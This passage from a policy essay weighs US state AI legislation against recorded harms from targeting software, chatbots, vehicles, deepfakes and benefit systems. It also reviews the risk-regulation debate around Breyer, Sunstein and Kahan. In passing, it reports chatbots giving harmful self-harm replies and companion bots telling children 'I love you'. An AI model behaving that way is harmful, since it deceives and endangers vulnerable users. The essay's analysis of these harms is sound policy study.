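| Deaths of US residents | Vehicles and chatbots, nearly level | At least 4% of state laws on chatbots in 2025; no count for vehicles |
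| All injuries, including violations of privacy | Sexual deepfakes | Nearly half of state laws in 2025, and a federal statute |
| Harm per decision | Automated benefit decisions | Part of the 14% on government use |
| Harm that a new state law could avoid | Unknown, but not targeting | None on targeting |

Counting only American residents removes every targeting death from the record. Of the 26 deaths that remain, vehicles account for 54% and chatbots for 46%. The record would therefore give a legislature that answers only to its own voters no reason to restrict targeting software. The claim that American lawmakers neglect targeting depends on giving weight to foreign lives. Most people would think it right to do so, but elections do little to encourage it.

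Deepfake laws do not look excessive given the number of victims, although they do given the number of recorded deaths. UNICEF estimates that 1.2 million children in 11 countries have been victims of sexual deepfakes, far more than any comparable count of people harmed by another use of AI. Chatbots have also given millions of bad replies about self-harm, but most of these probably do much less damage than a fake sexual image.

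Michigan's unemployment system ranks first in harm per decision, because more than nine in ten of the accusations that the state reviewed were wrong. The rate seems much lower for police face recognition. Curl and Rozenshtein report that American police had run nearly a million searches with Clearview AI's software by 2023. If all of the dozen or so known wrongful arrests came from those searches, the rate would be about one in 80,000. The true rate could be well above or below that, because some of the arrests came from other companies' software, police have run many more searches since, and nobody knows how many wrongful arrests remain undiscovered.

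Avoidable harm is the hardest measure to apply. State laws can't reduce the harm from Pentagon targeting, so states aren't wrong to leave it out of their legislation. Nearly every state now bans intimate deepfakes, so another law against them will usually prevent less harm than the first one did.

Richards and colleagues found that incidents with no known developer or deployer, most of them deepfakes, produced the strongest demand for legislation. But a criminal ban can't punish whoever made an image if nobody can identify them. Requiring websites to remove the image may still help the victim.

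The number of laws on an AI use appears to be a poor guide to the number of deaths linked to it, whether or not the count includes foreigners. When it does, targeting has the most deaths but no state laws. Among Americans alone, vehicles have the most, yet none of the 26 laws that impose duties on companies deals with driver assistance. Chatbots also do not appear to have received too much attention in 2025 relative to their share of recorded American deaths, though this is less certain because their role in the deaths attributed to them is only alleged.

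The evidence here doesn't show whether legislators give too little attention to AI in hiring and credit. These uses cause no recorded deaths, and nobody has counted the people whom biased software has wrongly rejected, who could number in the hundreds or the millions.

### When a use looks safe because it is regulated

A low level of harm may be the result of strict rules rather than a reason to relax them. Suppose regulators examine software that reads heart scans before anyone can sell it, but leave running-coach apps alone. If the heart-scan software causes little harm, that may be because regulators examined it.

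| | Heart-scan software | Running-coach app |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries a year without rules | 1,000 | 300 |
| Share that existing rules prevent | 90% | 0% |
| Injuries that actually happen | 100 | 300 |

If the legislature repealed the rules on heart-scan software, it would add 900 injuries a year. Someone who saw only the last row would miss this and conclude that the running app was three times as harmful and that regulators were wasting their time on heart scans.

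This problem also affects the 1987 study, because the EPA's experts ranked the risks that remained under the controls of the time. The Environmental Research Foundation notes that *Unfinished Business* warned that the agency's attention might be keeping some problems low-risk. Hazardous waste may have ranked low partly because the government was spending so much on it. In that case, moving the money to indoor air could have made waste dangerous again.

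Medical devices are the AI use most likely to look safe for this reason. The FDA can keep a faulty product off the market, so its recall records cover only products it allowed to be sold. The low crash rate of driverless cars may also be partly due to California's permits, although Waymo would have strong reasons to avoid crashes anyway. Rules can't explain much of the early record on AI companions, because New York didn't require crisis referrals until November 2025, and California didn't until two months later.

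Regulation can also make an AI application look more dangerous, because it often forces companies to report accidents. California's collision reports are far more complete than news coverage because state law requires them. Software that the FDA exempts from device rules may have fewer official injury reports, whether or not it is safer. Gailmard and colleagues note that early mandatory reporting systems in public health were a response to crises. Good records may therefore begin only after a hazard has lawmakers' attention.

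A fairer test would compare similar products under different rules, or the same product before and after a rule changes, and count injuries the same way in both cases. Colorado's weaker hiring law could have provided such a comparison if the stricter one had taken effect.

### How long laws take to follow harm

Comparing laws and harm in the same year can also understate the legislative response, because legislatures need time to react. Sewell Setzer died in February 2024, and his mother sued that October. New York enacted its first companion chatbot law the following spring, and California followed in autumn 2025. By New York University's count, companion chatbots were the subject of 2 of the 159 AI laws in 2025 (about 1%) and 14 of the 109 in the first half of 2026 (13%).

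President Trump's exemption for child safety laws may also have steered states towards the subject, though Brennen thinks child safety would have attracted plenty of attention anyway. Eight of the states that passed such laws in 2026 were under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control.

The delay can be much longer in Congress. Journalists reported on sexual deepfakes in December 2017, and Virginia had outlawed sharing them by mid-2019, but Congress did not pass the Take It Down Act until 2025. Gailmard and colleagues describe a "pacing problem", in which technology changes faster than legislatures can act, and add that state legislators mostly lack their own technical advisers. How long a new harm appears neglected may therefore depend on which legislature an analyst studies.

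The Minab strike happened in early 2026, so delay might explain why Congress has not yet responded to it. Delay is a poor explanation for the limited legislative response to discrimination by automated systems. Michigan's false fraud accusations ended in 2015, and legislators have had years of evidence of biased software since then. They have written many bills, but every broad one introduced in 2025 failed, and Colorado has since weakened its own law. California's legislature did pass a narrower bill in 2026. It would forbid employers to rely solely on software when they discipline or fire someone (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*).

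Lawmakers sometimes regulate a risk before it has killed anyone. In 2025 California and New York passed laws requiring developers of the most advanced AI models to plan for catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. Illinois has since gone further and now requires independent audits of some large developers, according to CCIA (2026), a technology trade association. No recorded catastrophe prompted these laws, so past deaths are a poor measure of their value, which depends on how much harm could occur in the future and how much of it the rules would prevent.

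## When is it right for rules to depart from expected harm?

Lawmakers who restrict a smaller harm more tightly than a larger one may be mistaken, or they may have a reason that expected harm doesn't account for. American lawyers and psychologists debated this for years in the context of chemicals and nuclear power, and much of what they said applies to AI.

### Breyer and Sunstein

In a 1993 book, Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge and later a US Supreme Court justice, made a well-known case for basing rules on expected harm. Zubler's (1994) review, also titled *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, retells Breyer's example of a toxic waste dump in New Hampshire. The clean-up cost an extra $9.3 million so that children could safely eat dirt from the site on 245 days a year instead of 70. The site was a swamp, so no children ate dirt there, and more than half of the volatile chemicals would have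 evaporated by 2000 anyway.

Breyer called this "tunnel vision", in which regulators pursue one goal so zealously that they lose sight of its drawbacks. He also complained that publicity largely determines which risks agencies take up, and that agencies spend very different sums to save a life. An aviation rule on cabin fires cost about $100,000 per life saved, while a rule on hazardous waste cost $4.2 billion. One set of sewage rules would have saved one life every five years but caused ten cancer deaths over the same period by encouraging incineration.

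Money spent on small risks can't save people from large ones. According to NCPA, a free-market think tank, the 185 measures in Tengs and Graham's study cost $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life, while the most cost-effective measures could have saved 1,230,000 for the same money. Heinzerling's objection that some of this money was not actually being spent applies to these figures too.

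Sunstein (2002) argues in *Probability Neglect* that public fear helps explain such results. When a possible outcome arouses strong emotions, people concentrate on how bad it would be and give too little thought to how likely it is. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee demonstrated this in 2001 by asking people what they would pay to avoid losing $20 or receiving a painful electric shock. The typical person would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing the money and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For the shock, the amounts were $7 and $10, so making it 99 times as likely raised the amount by less than half.

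Sunstein accepts that large differences in probability still affect what people do, but less than they should. People may also ignore a serious risk entirely. The political danger is that governments regulate heavily because voters fear something that is very unlikely to happen.

Breyer wanted a small group of experienced civil servants, insulated from politics, to set priorities across agencies. Joe Biden, who chaired Breyer's Senate confirmation hearing, called him "presumptuous and elitist". Breyer answered that such a group would replace thousands of scattered decisions with a few published choices that Congress and the public could understand. Zubler agreed with the economics but thought Breyer underestimated ordinary people, citing evidence that workers judge the dangers of their own jobs fairly accurately.

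Breyer's proposal would do little about the contrast in regulatory scrutiny between AI companions and military targeting. He had in mind something like the White House office that reviews federal regulations. That office does not review state laws, and the 1993 executive order that set out its reviews excluded most rules on military matters.

The argument about wasted money is also weaker for AI than for pollution. An agency with one budget has to choose between cleaning up a waste dump and reducing radon in homes. But a chatbot company that saved $10 million on age checks would not spend it on protecting civilians in Iran. AI rules mainly compete for legislators' and regulators' time, so Breyer's case is strongest as an argument about wasted time.

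### Slovic and Kahan

Paul Slovic, whose surveys identified the dread and unknown factors, argued in a 1987 article in *Science* that lay people have a richer idea of risk than experts do. They care about things that a count of expected deaths omits, such as whether people chose the risk, whether the benefits go to those in danger, and whether many could die at once.

Only some of the traits in Slovic's surveys are good reasons for a stricter rule. One test is whether people would still want the rule if they knew the true probability of harm. Someone who learns that a chemical plant has a one-in-a-million chance of exploding may stop dreading it, but can still reasonably object that the neighbours never agreed to it and get none of the profits. Consent and fairness pass this test better than gut-level dread. Sunstein concedes that ordinary people sometimes care, rationally, about values that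 experts disregard, but he denies that ignoring probability is one of them.

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, objected that many disputes over risk are really disputes over values. In *Fear of Democracy* (2005), Kahan, Slovic and colleagues argued that people form beliefs about danger that fit their picture of a good society, a tendency they call cultural cognition. If so, handing decisions to experts corrects factual errors but also removes the public's values from the law. They allowed that removing those values might be the best defence of Sunstein's plan, since cost-benefit analysis could keep the law out of divisive fights over whose way of life it endorses.

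Sunstein replied that cultural cognition is mostly another reasoning error. He wrote that officials should not neglect people's values, but that ignoring people's factual mistakes is not undemocratic. *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (Kahan and Slovic, 2006), a rejoinder to Sunstein, maintained that a genuine commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing popular fears.

If poor reasoning caused these disputes, the most careful thinkers should agree with one another more and come closer to the experts. Kahan and several colleagues found the reverse. Kahan (2016), in *Is cultural cognition an instance of "bounded rationality"?*, summarises surveys in which the most reflective people were the most polarised about climate change, fracking and concealed handguns. Experiments suggested that they used their reasoning ability to find evidence for their own side and explain away the rest.

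This is strong evidence against Sunstein's account of why people disagree, but weaker evidence against his advice. Kahan himself regards the result as a tragedy. One person's opinion on climate change has no effect on the climate, but an unpopular opinion can lose that person friends, so it makes sense for each individual to side with their group. When everyone does so, society is slow to accept the facts. Experts may still help establish those facts, even if they have no special authority over values.

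Kahan's theory fits military AI better than AI companions, because willingness to use military force predicts support for military AI, whereas more than 90% of both parties' voters oppose sexualised chatbots for minors. Sunstein's distinction between values and facts is still useful for companions. Legislators shouldn't write into law a parent's belief that chatbots kill thousands of teenagers a year, which may be wrong. But a parent who thinks that no company should sell a child a pretend lover is making a moral claim, which casualty figures can't disprove.

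### Children cannot consent

An adult who signs up for an AI companion accepts some risk. A twelve-year-old is much less able to judge what months of intimate conversation with a machine might do, so a legislature can reasonably give more weight to harm to children, though it is hard to say how much more. Suppose one rule would save teenagers 100 days of healthy life and another would save adults 400 days, at the same cost. A legislature that could pass only one and chose the teenagers' rule would be valuing a teenager's day at more than four of an adult's. Starr's ratio for involuntary risks doesn't help set the weight, since it rested on so little evidence.

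Children also take many risks they can't consent to, such as playing football and cycling to school, and the law mostly leaves those decisions to their parents. If a parent can consent on a child's behalf, the argument supports California's parental settings and China's requirement of a guardian's permission better than it supports New York's bans. Defenders of bans can reply that many parents never see the conversations. But that reply is stronger for an eight-year-old than for a seventeen-year-old, and New York treats the two alike.

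Not everyone gains the capacity to consent at 18. An adult who is suicidal or delusional may be less able to weigh the risks than a healthy teenager. The consent argument therefore supports letting adults have flattering chatbots, but it doesn't support leaving them without crisis referrals. This is a reason to close the gap that New York's Article 47 may leave for general-purpose assistants.

Civilians near a military target have not consented to the risk, and many of the dead at Minab were children. If lack of consent justifies special rules for chatbots, it justifies them at least as strongly for targeting software. Lack of consent alone cannot justify a ban, because civilians don't consent to artillery either, and a rule against every unconsented risk would forbid war. A more modest conclusion is that an army should have to show that its software does not increase the danger to civilians.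 No existing rule requires it to show this to anyone outside the government.

### Is it wrong to let a machine kill?

Many opponents of autonomous weapons would object to them even if they killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful executions, argued in 2013 that machines should not have the power of life and death over people because they lack morality and are not mortal. On this view, only someone who understands what it means to die should make the decision to kill a person.

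In a related objection, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that there may be nobody to hold responsible when an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime. The programmer could not have predicted the attack, the commander did not choose it, and punishing the machine would be pointless. The idea was still current in November 2026, when it appeared in the headline of Stanciuc's *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (2026), a news report on the Geneva talks.

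People who think outcomes for civilians should decide whether to ban autonomous weapons often cite the roboticist Ronald Arkin. He argues that such weapons might one day follow the laws of war better than people do, because a machine feels no fear or desire for revenge and can hold its fire when a frightened soldier would shoot. Suppose soldiers would kill 100 civilians in a campaign and autonomous weapons would kill 60. A government that banned the weapons would be accepting 40 more deaths to keep the decision to kill with humans, and those 40 people would presumably have preferred that it use the weapons. It is also unclear how much dignity the ban would preserve, since people killed by a landmine or a shell fired from 20 miles away get no individual consideration either.

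The most plausible position is probably that delegating a killing is wrong to some degree, but that saving enough lives can outweigh the wrong. Someone might reject autonomous weapons that killed 95 civilians instead of 100, yet accept ones that killed 10. Whether the weapons are acceptable then depends on how many lives they would save, and nobody has published evidence of that. Arkin's claim is a prediction, so a government that relies on it has good reason to test it before using the weapons, and no reason to resist a rule requiring such tests.

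The moral argument also fits poorly with the current distinction between autonomous weapons and targeting decision support. If a person must deliberate before a killing, an officer who spends 20 seconds on a name, as Israeli officers reportedly did with Lavender, barely meets the requirement. The argument would then support a minimum standard of review for targeting software, which the Geneva definition leaves out. Some campaigners already link such software to autonomous weapons. Løvold quotes Nicole van Rooijen, who runs the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, listing "AI in the targeting cycle" among the technologies that armies now use.

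A similar moral claim could apply to AI companions. A company that makes software tell a lonely child "I love you" may wrong the child by deceiving them, even if the child feels better afterwards. Even without evidence of injury, that would support New York's ban on claims of human emotion, but not a ban on chatbots giving personal opinions, which can be clearly presented as coming from a machine.

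### Catastrophes with unknown odds

Sunstein's case against public fear assumes that somebody knows the probability people are neglecting. In a footnote, he makes an exception for uncertainty, where nobody can assign a probability. People might then do well to follow the maximin principle, choosing the option with the least bad worst case.

This is close to the precautionary principle, which governments endorsed at the 1992 Rio Earth Summit. They agreed that when serious or irreversible environmental damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Sunstein later objected that strong versions of the principle give no guidance, because almost every precaution creates its own risks. Autonomous weapons illustrate the problem in the example below, which uses invented numbers of deaths.

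| | Weapons work as intended | Weapons start a war by accident | An enemy exploits the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government allows them | 1,000 | 500,000 | 1,000 |
| Government bans them | 2,000 | 2,000 | 600,000 |

The option that maximin favours depends on which disasters a government considers. If the government ignores the possible enemy, maximin favours a ban, because the worst result of a ban is 2,000 deaths, compared with 500,000 if the weapons are allowed. If the government takes the enemy into account, the worst result of a ban rises to 600,000 deaths, and maximin favours allowing the weapons.

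Precaution is more helpful for deciding when to act than for deciding what to forbid. Countries can agree on limits more easily before their armies have bought a weapon and trained with it, as they did with blinding lasers. Before the November conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that inaction would leave civilians "dangerously exposed" to fast-moving technology. That is a reasonable argument for negotiating now, but it doesn't settle what a treaty should forbid.

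Uncertainty about harm is a weaker argument for limits on software that supports targeting decisions, because armies use the software often enough to measure its mistakes. If outsiders don't know the error rate, that is largely because armies keep it secret. The remedy is to measure the rate and disclose it, at least to an inspector with security clearance, rather than to assume the worst.

The case for precaution with companion chatbots is mixed. A chatbot that slightly stunted the social development of millions of teenagers could do great damage before anyone noticed, and no good trial has ruled this out. But researchers could run such trials within a year or two, so the uncertainty supports temporary limits combined with research more than permanent bans. Limits also carry risks, as New York's memory rule does for a child who has talked about self-harm.

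### Cheap rules against small harms

A rule against a small harm can be better value than a rule against a large one if it costs much less. Suppose a rule on chatbots costs $2 million a year and prevents 40 serious injuries, which is $50,000 per injury. A rule on hospital software costs $600 million and prevents 300, which is $2 million per injury. The chatbot rule prevents 40 times as many injuries per dollar, although hospital software does more harm. Breyer would accept this, since he objected to poor value for money rather than to small harms as such. If preventing an injury is worth more than $2 million, though, the legislature should pass both rules.

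Crisis referrals are the best example among the companion laws. They need little new technology and interfere little with ordinary conversations. New York's ban on flattery may also be fairly cheap to follow, but nobody knows whether it is worth the cost because nobody has shown how many injuries it would prevent.

Some rules seem to impose little burden only because the burden falls on users. If 100 million adults each have to spend two minutes on an age check, they spend about 3.3 million hours in total. At $20 an hour, that time is worth about $67 million, which would not appear in any company's accounts. Users also lose privacy.

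A light burden is an equally good argument for some rules on targeting. An army could require officers to look at a recent satellite image before approving a building as a target. The officer with 60 proposals in an eight-hour shift would need an hour to spend a minute on each. At Minab, commercial images had shown a football pitch since 2018. An hour's delay can get soldiers killed in some battles, so the rule would need an exception for urgent threats. The rule would still cover many planned strikes on fixed buildings, where a minute's delay rarely matters.

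Defenders of the law of war could say that the existing duty to verify targets already requires this check. If so, writing it down would add even less of a burden.

### Is the law of war a better instrument?

The EU's legislators were right that product law is a poor fit for weapons. Product regulators normally try to prevent products from injuring people, but weapons are designed to injure them. Whether an attack is lawful depends on what the commander knew and on the military advantage at that moment, and regulators can't certify either before the weapon is sold. Product inspectors also couldn't examine much of the evidence without access to military secrets.

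Another reason for caution is Kaminski's concern that risk regulation leads policymakers to try to fix a technology instead of questioning its use. A certificate for targeting software might make the software seem acceptable and discourage governments from considering whether to use it at all.

These are good reasons to exclude weapons from the AI Act, but they don't justify leaving targeting without AI-specific rules elsewhere, since the law of war sets no standard for the software or the pace of the officers' work.

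The argument that general law is enough would also undermine companion laws such as New York's new statute, since consumer protection law already covers chatbots. General law deals better with chatbots than with targeting, because families can sue and obtain the chat logs. Kaminski notes that the lighter kind of risk regulation now common for AI lacks the feedback that lawsuits provide. Targeting has neither the lawsuits nor the regulation, so it needs specific rules more than chatbots do.

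Those rules need not resemble product law. Kaminski distinguishes several models of risk regulation, one of which treats it as democratic oversight. Her example is the National Environmental Policy Act, a US law that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before going ahead. A defence ministry could likewise assess its targeting software and report the error rates to a parliamentary committee in a closed session. The committee would then have the error rates, though a weak one might ignore them.

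### Limits that only one state adopts

A government may refuse to limit its weapons because a limit that rivals ignore could leave it weaker without making anyone safer. This is a serious argument against a country giving up autonomous weapons on its own, since civilians might be no better off if the other side kept them and won more battles.

Fear of rivals is a much weaker argument against rules that reduce mistakes. When an army stops bombing schools in error, fewer children die whatever its rivals do. That fear therefore can't justify having no standard for checking proposed targets, unless the checks slow the army so much that it loses something important.

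The argument hardly applies to AI companions, because a New York law can protect teenagers in New York even if Texas has none. The law may still fail if large companies turn away teenagers, who then move to foreign apps that ignore American law. That risk is a reason to make mainstream chatbots safer for minors rather than give companies an incentive to exclude them.

States have sometimes given up weapons unilaterally. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and a treaty banning them opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme. The example supports both sides, since Nixon's decision helped to create a worldwide ban but did not stop his country's main rival from cheating. The United States could accept that risk because it still had nuclear weapons. An army that gave up autonomous drones today might be taking a bigger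 risk, but an army that made its officers check a recent photograph would lose only a little time.
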